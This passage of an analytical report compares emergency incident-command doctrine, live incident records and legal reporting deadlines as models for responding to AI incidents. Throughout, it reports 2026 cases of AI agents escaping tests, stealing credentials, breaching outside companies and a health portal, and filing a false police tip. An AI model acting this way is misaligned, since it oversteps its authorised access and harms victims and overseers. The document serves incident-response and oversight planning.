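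Despite the similar name, this is a looser arrangement than unified command on a fire. The directive does not change any agency's authority or chain of command, and a private victim still runs its own recovery. The group can give agencies a shared picture of the incident and a place to agree on who does what, but no one in it can order a company to reconnect a server or keep one offline. The plan also assumes that there is an attacker to pursue and a victim to help. In July 2026 the "attacker" was OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI had good reason to stop once it understood what was happening. CISA published a draft revision of the plan, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), eighteen months before such a case arose.

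### The British version

British emergency services have reached a similar position without adopting the American forms. In 2012, after inquiries into earlier disasters had repeatedly found the same communication failures, the police, fire and ambulance services began a joint programme called the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). Each service keeps its own commander, but the joint doctrine tells those commanders to meet in one place as early as possible, communicate in plain language, coordinate their priorities, assess the risks together and establish shared situational awareness.

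To start that process, the first responders at the scene send a METHANE message, whose letters stand for seven facts:

- **M**ajor incident: whether anyone has declared one
- **E**xact location
- **T**ype of incident
- **H**azards, present or suspected
- **A**ccess: which routes are safe to use
- **N**umber of casualties, and how badly hurt they are
- **E**mergency services present and still needed

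A METHANE message can be sent by radio in under a minute, much less time than it takes to complete a four-page incident briefing. The listener can also use the format as a checklist and ask about any missing item. Police, fire and ambulance services share the format, so a fire control room can pass a police officer's message to an ambulance crew without rewording it.

Most of the mnemonic's letters carry over to an AI incident with little change. The location becomes the accounts and machines involved, the casualties become the organisations affected, and access could mean which communication channels responders can still trust. The mnemonic has no letter for whether the harm is still going on, which almost every party needs to know.

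### The night of the Manchester Arena attack

At 22:31 on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena. By then JESIP was several years old, and all the responding services had adopted it. Sir John Saunders chaired the public inquiry, and the second volume of his report, *Emergency Response* (November 2022), examines how they used it.

British Transport Police was responsible for the site because it adjoins a railway station. The force declared a major incident at 22:39 but did not tell the other services. Greater Manchester Police had more officers and the wider responsibility for the city. Its force duty officer, the inspector running the initial response from the control room, declared Operation Plato at 22:47. This is the national plan for an attack by armed terrorists who may still be moving and killing. The declaration affects where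 unarmed responders can safely go, but he did not tell the ambulance or fire services. His force did not declare a major incident until almost 01:00.

Each service then acted on its own understanding of the situation. A fire service liaison officer could not reach the duty officer by telephone and chose a meeting point at a fire station well away from the Arena. Some crews close enough to hear the explosion drove away from it. The first fire engines arrived more than two hours after the bomb went off. Only three paramedics went into the City Room to help the injured, and police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising boards and pieces of crowd barrier because there were no stretchers. Saunders concluded that one of the men who died, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote chance an eight-year-old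 girl, Saffie-Rose Roussos, would have survived too.

These delays had other causes, including excessive caution among fire service commanders. But many of the missing facts were simple, and someone in another service already knew them. Police officers in the City Room could see that no gunman was there. If the services' commanders had met in one place near the Arena, a firefighter could have asked one of those officers.

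The findings support the case for a common procedure, since the services failed where they departed from it, but they also show the weakness of relying on one person. The plans gave the force duty officer more tasks in the first minutes than he could have done, and the police had been warned of this. In an exercise the year before, the duty officer had been overloaded in much the same way. When a commander can't answer the telephone, everyone who needs an answer has to wait, and a doctrine that sends information through that person makes the delay worse. The American system is meant to prevent this by limiting how many people report to each supervisor and by giving planning and liaison to others, but those others have usually not arrived in the first half-hour.

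### What research has found

The earliest figure in the system's favour is a 1974 forecast that reflects its designers' hopes, since no one had yet used the system on a fire. Chase cites the forecast, a preliminary assessment that the full FIRESCOPE design could cut the combined annual cost of fire protection and fire losses by more than 15 per cent.

The most influential favourable study is Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts's *The Incident Command System* (2001). They interviewed members of a large county fire department in California, observed its work and read its documents to explain how an organisation with so many rules could cope with fast and unpredictable events. They concluded that good crews used the rules flexibly. Commanders added posts only as an incident grew and moved people between roles when the work changed. Authority over a decision could pass temporarily to whoever had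 the relevant expertise, even if they were junior. When a plan failed, crews withdrew and reorganised. Supervisors tolerated improvisation as long as it stayed within known limits.

Bigley and Roberts also described how these crews kept track of a situation. Commanders held a broad picture, supervisors lower down held more detailed pictures of their own areas, and everyone worked to keep the pictures consistent as conditions changed. Much of this updating took place in conversation, which suggests that the forms were not what made the system work. The study covered one skilled department and did not compare it with others that organised themselves differently, so it cannot show how much of the success came from the system and how much from the people.

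Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre were more doubtful in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006). Drawing on research into urban search and rescue teams at nine disasters, they judged the system a partial solution that worked well under three conditions: the people using it already belonged to a community, with shared training and some trust in one another; the tasks were routine for them, even if the disaster was not; and few new groups, such as volunteers who organised on the spot, were taking part. Search and rescue teams met the first two conditions among themselves, but the people around them often did not. The sample is limited to nine disasters seen mainly through one kind of team, though it covers a far wider range of circumstances than a single fire department.

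Defenders argue that many of the system's apparent failures, both in Manchester and during Hurricane Katrina in 2005 (the case critics cite most often), happened because people did not use it. They say responders had too little training, officials bypassed the chain of command, or nobody set up a joint command post. Saunders's recommendations fit this argument, since he wanted the services to train and practise JESIP properly and did not propose replacing it.

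The reply that people did not use the system is often right in a particular case. But if every failure is explained this way, no outcome could count against the system. An emergency procedure has to be usable by tired and frightened people, many of whom practise it once a year. If trained services repeatedly fail to apply it in the first half-hour of an emergency, that is evidence about the procedure as well as the training. The fairest test would compare organisations that practise different methods with equal effort, and neither of these two studies made that comparison.

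### Who would command an AI incident

Inside one company, the case for a single commander is fairly strong. A developer's researchers, security staff and executives share an employer who can appoint a commander, train everyone and settle disputes. OpenAI's plan to define who may pause, isolate and restart systems is a step toward this. But a command system starts only when somebody decides there is an incident, and in June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff decided there wasn't one. On 5 July there plainly was one, and a commander who asked every team that had recently dealt with Artifactory for a written briefing might have learned of the message board.

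Buck and his colleagues' conditions look hard to meet across companies. The staff of an AI developer, a hosting company and a government agency seldom train together, and none of them routinely deals with an agent that attacks on its own initiative. Customers, outside investigators and security firms also join the response quickly.

There is also no obvious commander. The developer can stop its agents and read their records, but it may be liable for what they did, and it has no right to direct work on the victim's systems. The victim knows best which services it needs back first, but it cannot invite the developer to a joint command post until it learns whose agents did the damage. A government may be able to order both companies to preserve evidence or help, but CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) observes that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and that the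 US government is trying to catch up.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants the government to make the AI centre at NIST, then called CAISI, the lead among federal agencies for AI risks. It also recommends closer links between the organisations that would have to respond, regular exercises that include companies and non-profit groups, a review after each incident, and a role for AI companies in rewriting CISA's response playbooks. An interagency lead would help by giving a developer one office to call, but that office would coordinate other agencies, which is a different job from setting objectives for a developer and the company its agents have harmed.

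The US agencies' key practices of October 2026 leave the main decisions with the company running the agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have policies for shutting agents down when they act in unintended ways or when monitoring fails. Operators should preserve the model and its environment as far as an investigation requires. Before restarting agents, they should check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk. National Law Review reports that the practices also include drills, severity scores and channels for receiving reports. A well-staffed channel could greatly help a victim, who would otherwise have to go through customer support to find the right person at a developer.

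Federal policy favours building on what exists. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Raunak and Cihon quote in their slides, calls for adding AI incidents to "existing incident response doctrine". ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop asked for common reporting formats, consistent terms and joint exercises. California's fire agencies wanted much the same things after 1970.

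Unified command is the best-fitting part of the doctrine because it doesn't require anyone to surrender authority. Once a developer and a victim know they are dealing with the same incident, each could name a commander, and the two could agree on a short list of objectives for the next few hours. They might agree, for example, to cancel every stolen credential by noon, and not to wipe any machine until the other company has copied the logs it needs. A government liaison could sit with them, warn other possible victims, and use legal powers if the companies could not agree. The developer's commander would still decide when to restart the model, and the victim's would still decide when to restore service.

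This would work less well if the developer could not stop the agents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, considers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI system and the consequences could be catastrophic. The developer would then lose its strongest claim to lead the response, though it would still know the system best. Cloud companies, network operators and governments would hold more of the useful powers, and a command built around one developer and one victim would have to bring them in within hours. They could join that quickly only if everyone had already agreed on who can make commitments for each organisation, which terms to use and how to share evidence that their lawyers would prefer to withhold.

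## The case for live records and direct exchange

Suppose that at 03:40, during the overnight agent test, an engineer finds that the stray requests came through an account at a cloud company. The cloud company could suspend the account within minutes, but if it has to wait for the next status summary, it won't hear about the problem until 07:30, when the operational period ends. The same summary will go to the lawyer, who doesn't need the account name and is still waiting to hear whether anyone has telephoned the software company.

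People who favour live records point to cases like this. They want responders to write down each change as it happens, in a document that anyone with access can read at any time, and to speak directly to whoever needs a particular fact. Defenders of fixed cycles can answer that the Incident Command System has never prevented responders from calling one another, and the firefighters Bigley and Roberts studied did much of their updating in conversation. But an organisation still has to decide whether to build its routine around scheduled reports or direct exchange.

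### Google's method

Software companies have had a lot of practice at this because their services fail often. The best-known written method is Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in a 2016 book by the engineers who keep the company's services running. (Google has since published a completely rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*.)

The chapter begins with a fictional outage in which everyone does their job as they see it. Mary, the engineer on call, sees three of her five data centres fail in quick succession. She is too busy to tell anyone what she is doing, and vice presidents keep asking her when it will be over. Then Malcolm, a colleague she didn't know was involved, installs his own change, which crashes the remaining servers.

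Google's remedy borrows a good deal from the Incident Command System, including the role of commander. The commander tracks the overall state of the incident, assigns the other roles and holds any role nobody else has taken. An operations lead works on the fault, and only the operations team may change the system, which rules out what Malcolm did. A communications lead sends periodic updates to the responders and other stakeholders. A planning lead arranges handovers, orders dinner and lists every temporary change so that someone can reverse it later.

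The larger difference from the fire service is in the paperwork. Google describes keeping a live incident document as the commander's most important responsibility. Several people should be able to edit it at once, and it can be messy as long as it works and the most important information is at the top. It should also run on a different system from the one under repair, so the team responsible for Google Docs keeps its incident documents elsewhere. AI incidents add another reason for this precaution, because an agent that has entered the company's network might be able to read or alter a record kept there.

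Handing over command requires a conversation even when the document is up to date. The outgoing commander briefs their replacement by telephone or video, says "You're now the incident commander, okay?", and stays on the call until the new commander firmly accepts. Someone then tells everyone else who is in charge. With only a written note, each commander could think the other was on duty.

Google says the method shortened its average recovery time, though the chapter gives no figures. The chapter also lists three conditions, any one of which is enough to declare an incident: the problem needs a second team, customers can see it, or an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved it. These conditions suit outages, but they would probably not have led OpenAI's on-call staff to declare an incident over what they found on 27 June, since no customer could see it and the staff thought they had explained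 it.

The word "incident" can discourage people from starting a record. Google's later chapter *Incident Response* advises engineers to declare incidents early and often. Security staff may hesitate to do so, according to slides published in 2026 by USENIX, an association of computing professionals. To them, a "security incident" means that a malicious actor has verifiably gained access, and using the term brings in company lawyers, compliance staff and possibly regulators. The slides describe avoiding this problem by running the same process for lesser "events". An AI developer could likewise open a live record for an odd observation without first deciding whether to call it an incident.

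### How a latecomer catches up

In Google's second version of Mary's outage, Mary asks a colleague, Sabrina, to take command. Sabrina emails the vice presidents a short account and updates the live document with what Mary tells her. When two more engineers join, they read the document and start work without asking Mary to explain anything.

Google's *Example Incident State Document* shows what such a reader would see. In it, a fictional Shakespeare search service has collapsed because someone discovered a new sonnet. The table compares the document's main parts with what a researcher called in at 03:40 might find in a similar record of the overnight test.

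| Part of the record | Google's example | The overnight test at 03:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The search service is failing because its index lacks the new sonnet | One agent contacted an outside company's server; 38 of 40 copies have stopped and staff are checking two |
| Roles | The commander and the leads for operations, planning and communications | The same, plus the person who is telephoning the software company |
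| Exit criteria | The sonnet is in the index, and the service has run normally for at least 30 minutes | Staff have confirmed that all 40 copies have stopped, cancelled the 04:00 batch and reached the company |
| To-do list | Each task, marked done or still to do | Cancel the batch: done. Reach the company: still to do |
| Timeline | Actions with times and names, newest first | 03:38, analyst: no reply from the company, trying its hosting provider |

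The researcher can read this in a minute and see that two copies need her attention. The exit criteria are especially useful because they define in advance when the incident is over. If OpenAI had written down that a shutdown was complete only when staff had searched for unlisted checkpoints, it would have been harder to claim on 23 July that all workloads were shut down.

Google also uses schedules. Its template requires an update to the detailed status at least every four hours and whenever the communications lead changes, and Google's *Incident Management Guide* has the lead send regular updates to stakeholders. The schedule sets a minimum number of updates, but responders add most of the information as events happen. In the example, they make six timeline entries in 33 minutes.

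### What coordination costs

Laura Maguire, who studied software outages for her doctorate at Ohio State University, argues that even Google's version may depend too much on the commander. She described one of these outages in ACM Queue in 2019. At 9:22 one morning, a user asked in a service's community chat whether anyone else was getting errors. By 9:23 five responders were checking logs, and at 9:25 users received a first notice. In less than seven minutes, the responders proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Within ten minutes, ten people were working on the problem and had asked three other services' support teams for help.

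A half-hourly report would have spared most readers the five dead ends. But the three other support teams and anyone joining the response needed to know immediately which explanations had not yet been ruled out.

Working with others adds mental effort and delay, which Maguire calls the costs of coordination. To bring in one more expert, a responder has to work out which skill is missing, find out who has it and is awake, wait for an answer, arrange access to the tools and prepare a briefing. These tasks are small on an ordinary day, but during a fast outage they take time and attention from the repair, and the responder may give up on help that is available.

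She objects to having a single commander because the job requires following the fault closely enough to anticipate its next effect while also keeping track of who is doing what, and concentrating on one makes it harder to do the other. According to ACM Queue, one commander can still manage a slow or predictable incident with few participants. But in a fast and unfamiliar incident, every request waits for the same person, as requests did for the police duty officer in Manchester.

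Maguire spent two summers with incident response teams at IBM. Her *Controlling the Cognitive Costs of Coordination During Incident Response* (2019) describes chat channels in which several hundred people followed the responders' conversation. Following along helped some of them see when their skills would be needed, but their presence could distract the core team so much that it moved to a private channel. The team could then think without interruption, but everyone else lost sight of its progress. Managers who review an incident afterwards often treat private channels as a breach of discipline and try to ban them. Maguire would let small groups split off and have someone report their results to the others.

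Her research also shows why a chat log is a poor substitute for a live record. A log contains everything, so a newcomer has to scroll through it to find the decisions and the explanations that haven't been ruled out. The most specialised people often arrive last, when the pressure is greatest. NASA's mission control makes catching up easier by letting flight controllers listen to one another's voice channels, so those coming on duty pick up much of the situation before anyone briefs them.

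In *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire (2020) concludes that incident command can make outages take longer to resolve. She examined 62 incident responses at four organisations. In her slides for another talk, *How Many Is Too Much?*, she makes the milder claim that command should be "A role, not THE role". She instead recommends "adaptive choreography", in which responders share the commander's coordinating work and change how they divide it as the incident develops. *Adaptive Choreography & other tales of the secret lives of SREs* gives small-scale examples. An engineer says "I'm checking the logs" or announces that she is about to stop some jobs, and colleagues adjust without waiting for an instruction.

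These studies describe in detail how engineers work, but they can't establish how much time a commander adds to a response. Serious outages tend to last longer and are more likely to get a commander, so longer outages would tend to have commanders even if commanders helped. Maguire went on to lead research at Jeli.io, a company that makes incident management software. Most of the people she watched knew their own systems and had colleagues they could call on, which would be less true of a developer and a victim meeting for the first time. Her finding about interruptions probably applies to AI incidents more readily than her doubts about command, because an analyst tracing forty agents has as little attention to spare as an engineer repairing a server.

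### Compatible pictures

In the theory of distributed situation awareness, awareness belongs to a whole system, so responders might need only compatible pictures of an incident. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) proposed the theory's foundations in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*.

Their first example is a crew at a chemical fire. A handheld gas analyser detects toxic fumes above a set threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, understands that he is in danger and decides to leave. The incident commander can't see the display, but she sees him pause in the doorway, concludes that something is wrong and orders the crew back to their vehicles. She never learns the gas level and doesn't need to. Each stage produced what the next one needed in time for someone to act.

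On this theory, two people's goals determine whether their awareness should overlap. One person can also make up for what another has missed, as when a firefighter warns a colleague who hasn't seen the reading. Stanton and colleagues add that people can know who knows what, and so where to turn for a fact they lack. They also warn that signals such as the pause in the doorway may mean nothing to outsiders. This is a serious limit in an AI incident, because a remark that would alarm every researcher at a developer could go unnoticed at the company the developer's agent has entered.

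The researchers applied the theory to the control room of a Royal Navy frigate, using a simulator on land. They sat behind officers and listened to their radio exchanges as the crew dealt with air, surface and underwater threats. The officers in the control room work from sensors, while the officer of the watch looks at the sea from the bridge. If the control room orders a turn that looks dangerous from the bridge, the officer of the watch can overrule it. These different views make the ship safer, provided that the control room and the bridge speak to each other before the turn.

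There is some evidence that the theory describes something useful. In a doctoral thesis, *Distributed Situation Awareness*, Sorensen found that distributed awareness correlated strongly with good task performance, and that a team's organisation appeared to affect this relationship. The more effective teams communicated a great deal, and in a different pattern from the less effective ones. This is a correlation, so good teams may simply find it easier to communicate. It also complicates Maguire's account, since more communication should take more effort. Perhaps effective teams put that effort into exchanges that somebody needs, but we can't confirm this by counting messages.

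### One phrase, several meanings

Compatible pictures still depend on people understanding what others tell them. In *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking* (2013), Jeroen Wolbers and Kees Boersma found that emergency responders in the Netherlands often interpreted the same information differently, because each judged it by what it meant for their own work. They preferred to think of a common operating picture as a trading zone, where people from different professions negotiate what a piece of information means for each of them. They criticised the idea of it as a warehouse, where one organisation deposits a fact and another collects it unchanged.

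The sentence "The agent is contained" could cause this kind of trouble in an AI incident. A security analyst might mean that the agent has lost its network access. A researcher might think that nobody can run the model at all, and a lawyer might think that the company knows everything the agent took. All three could read the sentence in a fully up-to-date live record and still make incompatible plans. The lawyer can clear this up by asking, "Does that mean we know what it copied?" Making the record faster or the form tidier won't produce that question, but a planning meeting might give the lawyer a chance to ask it.

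### Endsley's reply

*Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* applies Mica Endsley's three levels of awareness to whole systems. Endsley rejected the theory of distributed situation awareness in 2015. She objected that if awareness is a property of the system, then it seems to be enough for the necessary awareness to exist somewhere in it. But the person who has to make the decision may not have that awareness.

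OpenAI's experience illustrates her worry. Some staff knew about the message board before 5 July but the response leaders did not, so it would be odd to say the company was aware of the problem.

Defenders of the distributed theory say this misreads them. In their view, awareness emerges from the interactions among a system's parts, so information that never reaches the person who needs it doesn't count as part of the system's awareness. They would describe June as a failed exchange between the on-call staff and the response leaders, while Endsley would say the leaders lacked awareness. On either account, the remedy is to make sure such a finding reaches the leaders.

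Part of the disagreement is over terminology. Stanton and colleagues say that a gas analyser has awareness at least in the sense that it holds relevant information, while Endsley reserves the term for people. Stanton and colleagues also contrast their view with shared awareness, which they take to imply shared requirements and purposes. But Endsley's version has only ever required people to agree on matters where their tasks overlap, not to know everything.

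Researchers still disagree about what to examine when a response goes wrong. Endsley's approach starts with what each decision-maker understood, while the distributed approach starts with the exchanges between people and tools. Proponents of the distributed approach think that looking for shared awareness could direct attention to the wrong parts of the task, and they expect people's pictures of the situation to overlap only briefly. *Is it really better to share?*, a later paper from the same school, examines whether team members share one picture or hold different, compatible ones. The answer affects how researchers should measure awareness, which is a separate dispute.

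For someone designing status reports, the distributed theory better explains why the lawyer and the analyst should receive different information. Endsley's theory guards better against complacency, because it requires somebody to check that a particular person has understood. Salmon and Plant, in *Distributed situation awareness*, extend the distributed theory to automated vehicles, the COVID-19 pandemic and whole societies. At that scale, it is hard to say which missing exchange mattered without first naming a decision and the person who had to make it.

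### When the record goes stale

A missing report is easy to notice, but a page that nobody has edited since 01:00 looks much like a page about a quiet night. Readers may also rely on it more than on an old report because they expect it to be current. Google's four-hour limit would be far too long for the overnight test, where the agents could take 57,600 actions in that time.

Responders can put a time and a name on each important line, and confirm the line even when nothing has changed. The time in "38 of 40 stopped, checked 03:36" helps readers judge how far to trust the count. Software can enter some facts automatically. Google's teams use programs that copy alerts into the incident chat, and a developer could do the same with a count of running agents. But if the program fails, the last count stays on the page, so readers also need a warning when updates stop. These remedies partly restore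 the reporting schedule, but each fact has its own interval instead of one interval for the whole report.

### Readers who don't know the system

One entry in Google's sample timeline reads that an indexing job is complete and "awaiting Bigtable replication to all clusters". An engineer at Google would know from this roughly how much longer to wait, but a lawyer or an executive who joined last month would not. A live record written by specialists is most useful to other specialists, whereas the author of a standard form at least has to fill in boxes that a stranger can understand.

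Google handles this with the summary at the top of the document and separate emails to executives. Both go out of date faster than the timeline because someone has to take the time to rewrite them. A language model is well suited to this job, since it could read the whole record and write one version for the lawyer and another for the security team. Google's *Incident Management Guide* already suggests automating the analysis of an incident's severity and the services and locations it affects.

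*Accelerating incident response using generative AI* (2024) reports a test by Google's security staff of incident summaries written by a language model. Reviewers compared 50 of these with 50 written by people, without being told which were which. They rated the model's summaries 10 per cent higher, and using the model cut the time spent writing a summary by about half. Google was testing its own tool on its own incidents. The results are good evidence that a model can save responders some writing, but they don't show whether readers of the summaries made better decisions.

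Omissions are the bigger danger because a reader can question a strange claim but can't see a missing one. A summary might leave out the limits on a finding, for example. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten language models and found that their summaries of scientific papers often did this. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in human-written ones. Asking the models to be accurate tended to make the problem worse.

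Incident records differ from scientific papers, and newer models may well do better. Still, a summary that drops a limit can turn "38 of 40 copies have stopped" into "the agents have stopped". It would be sensible to have the model copy numbers, times and unknowns word for word and link each sentence to the entry it came from. A responder short of time could then check just the few claims on which a decision depends.

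### No agreed moment to decide

At a planning meeting, anyone with a doubt has to voice it or stay silent in front of colleagues. Readers of a live record don't have to make that choice in front of anyone. Ten people may see that two copies of an agent are still unaccounted for, and each may assume that one of the others is deciding what to do.

A team can record pending decisions alongside the facts. An entry such as "Restart the evaluation? Head of security to decide by 14:00, after hearing from the research team" names the decision-maker, the deadline and the people to consult. The team can also agree beforehand on when to take urgent actions, so that an analyst who sees a second agent leave its test pauses the whole batch without asking. The fictional team in Google's example also holds a short conference call at 5:45, before its 6 o'clock handover.

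This answer works well for stopping things. It is less convincing for a restart such as the one OpenAI approved on 7 July, where waiting an hour for a meeting would have done little harm and the people with the relevant knowledge were outside the group making the decision. Those people might never have opened a live record about a damaged package store. A meeting invitation would at least have prompted somebody to ask who else should attend.

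### Opening the record to another company

Vendors now run many of the services that companies depend on, and incidents often cross company boundaries. *Embracing the Multi-Party Dilemma* (2023), by Sarah Butt of SentinelOne and Alex Elman of Indeed, describes lessons from such incidents at three companies. A live record is hard to use in these incidents because a good internal record contains early guesses, staff names, customer data and perhaps working credentials. If the company expects to show it to an outsider, its lawyers will want to review each entry first, and the record will no longer be live. Responders may also stop writing down their doubts.

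Two companies can avoid this by sharing a second, much smaller record. It would hold the accounts, addresses and credentials involved, the times of activity, what each side has already blocked, and the questions each side needs the other to answer. The engineers who know the evidence should also be able to speak to each other without going through customer support.

The July incident partly supports this proposal. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence in a single exchange on 20 July, and no scheduled report would have improved on that. But neither company had a reason to start a shared record on 17 July, when each thought it was dealing with an ordinary customer enquiry.

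## Legal deadlines for notifying governments and voluntary exchange during a response

A commander or a live record can improve reporting among people who have already agreed to work together, but neither gives a developer a reason to tell an outsider that its agent has done harm. Disclosing the harm may lead to a lawsuit or an investigation, while staying silent has few consequences for the developer unless somebody else finds out. People who hold the third view think developers will therefore not reliably volunteer bad news, so the law must specify what they report, to whom and by when. During the response, organisations would exchange any other information they need by agreement.

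The disclosures of 2026 give this view some support. A Reuters story published by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, says that OpenAI and other developers often revealed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half of those incidents reached an outside party. The executive thinks the real number is probably above 80, though that is a personal tally.

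A developer may disclose an incident late because it discovered the incident late, so a late disclosure doesn't prove that anyone was hiding something. A legal deadline can shorten only the time between learning of an incident and reporting it.

### What developers must report, and when

Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents (European Commission, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025). The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A separate Code of Practice sets the number of days providers have to report, and its text appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. California's SB 53 requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will also require incident reports.

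| Rule | What triggers a report | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days | A voluntary way to meet the duty in the AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Within 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | Within 10 days | As above |
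| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days | As above |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | Within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

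Companies do not have to follow the EU Code if they show that they comply with the Act in another way. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's law is binding, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the United States.

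The EU and California differ most in what they require after the first report. Under the EU Code, a developer updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. California lets a developer amend its report if it learns more but requires neither updates nor a final report, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's own internal use of the model. The EU's first report also requires the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved, what the developer has done in response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The analysis of causes can come later, and the developer records which facts it doesn't yet have.

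This largely answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short timelines leave no room for thorough analysis, because a developer can report what happened before it knows why. But someone still has to write the report, and in the first two days that person is probably also needed for the response.

Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the duty to report also covers cases where the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm. A company with a strong suspicion would therefore find it hard to justify waiting for proof. California's 15-day period starts from "discovering" the incident, and the reporting section doesn't specify whether a suspicion counts as a discovery.

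What counts as an incident is also open to argument. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm page, summarises California's definition as including model behaviour that causes or materially risks death or serious injury. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives harm from the loss of control of an agent as an example. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July but injured nobody at Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue either way. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the case much better.

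None of the three rules in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by the developer's agent, so a developer could meet every deadline above while the victim was still trying to identify the intruder. Other laws may require notification, for instance if the agent has taken personal data.

### Where the time went

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

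How much of that delay was OpenAI's choice depends on when in August it discovered the incident. If it found out on the 1st, detection took 44 days and reporting took another 40. If it found out on the 31st, detection took 74 days and reporting took 10. Either way, more than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew about the incident.

A five-day limit, counted from the day OpenAI found out, would have brought the notice forward by 5 to 35 days. California's 15-day limit might not have brought it forward at all. Both limits also apply to notices sent to EU or California authorities. California's officials may pass a report to the federal government or to state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

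Of the other long delays of 2026, the 72-day delay over Anthropic's false police tip was all time to detect, so a notification deadline would not have shortened it. Google's delay of roughly four months ran from May, when Gemini breached three companies, until Google confirmed the breach, according to TechRadar. Confirmation comes between detection and notification, so a deadline's effect depends on whether it counts from suspicion or from proof. If Google already had a reasonable suspicion in June, a rule that counts from proof would have let it wait until September, while the EU's wording probably would not. TechRadar gives no date for Google's first suspicion, so it isn't possible to say how much time the EU's wording would have saved.

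OpenAI was much quicker in July, when it contacted Hugging Face on the day its staff found the stolen credentials. A developer may act faster when it needs something from the victim, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

In the cases where the dates are known, better detection would save more time than a stricter deadline. Developers who sign the EU Code agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell outsiders how to report a problem directly. A rule could also set a deadline for the search that follows a first discovery. For example, a developer that had reported one escaped agent might have 30 days to search its records for others. Without such a rule, a company has some reason not to look very hard, since its reporting deadline starts only when it finds something.

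Late notice can also leave victims without evidence, because companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga executive. If the Australian agency that runs the portal did the same, it would have had six days after OpenAI's notice to copy its records of 18 June before they were deleted. Under the same policy, the companies that Gemini breached in May would have had no logs of the breaches left. Developers that follow the EU Code keep their own documentation for at least five years, but that doesn't help a victim who wants to check the developer's account against the victim's own logs.

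### What the key practices add

The US agencies' key practices of 16 October 2026 partly fill the gap in the laws by covering victims as well as governments. Under the practices, according to National Law Review, developers should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target. In July, that would have meant notifying both Hugging Face and the unnamed company where OpenAI's agents stored files.

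Developers should then share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. A transcript records what an agent did and, if the developer kept it, the agent's written reasoning. A transcript could have helped Hugging Face, which took its intruder for a single agent. The practices also call for sharing lessons with other model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers, who may be running similar tests.

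Under the practices, a developer first makes the reports the law requires, including any to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily tells NIST's AI centre and the National Security Agency about control incidents and near-misses. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a description of only the damaged computers would look like an ordinary break-in.

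Near-misses are useful to report because they come before the harm. A report to the two agencies about OpenAI's finding of 27 June could have prompted a warning to other developers, or at least a question to OpenAI. But OpenAI's response leaders apparently didn't know about the finding, so they couldn't have volunteered it. Voluntary reporting to governments therefore depends on internal escalation rules, which OpenAI was still writing in August.

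Developers should have people verify the key facts of an incident, and should also cross-check those facts using models from a different family than the model that caused it. Investigators increasingly need AI to read the records, as Wijk and colleagues did, and a model closely related to the one under investigation may overlook the same things or fail to flag the same odd reasoning. In the overnight test, a person would confirm from the list of running programs that 38 of the 40 copies had stopped, and another company's model would read the transcripts to see whether any copy had passed instructions to the rest.

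A developer that wants help from a rival's model has to arrange in advance for the model's safety filters to let attack records through, which they did not do for Hugging Face. It also has to be willing to send its own agent's transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on its own machines avoids both problems, though that model may be less capable.

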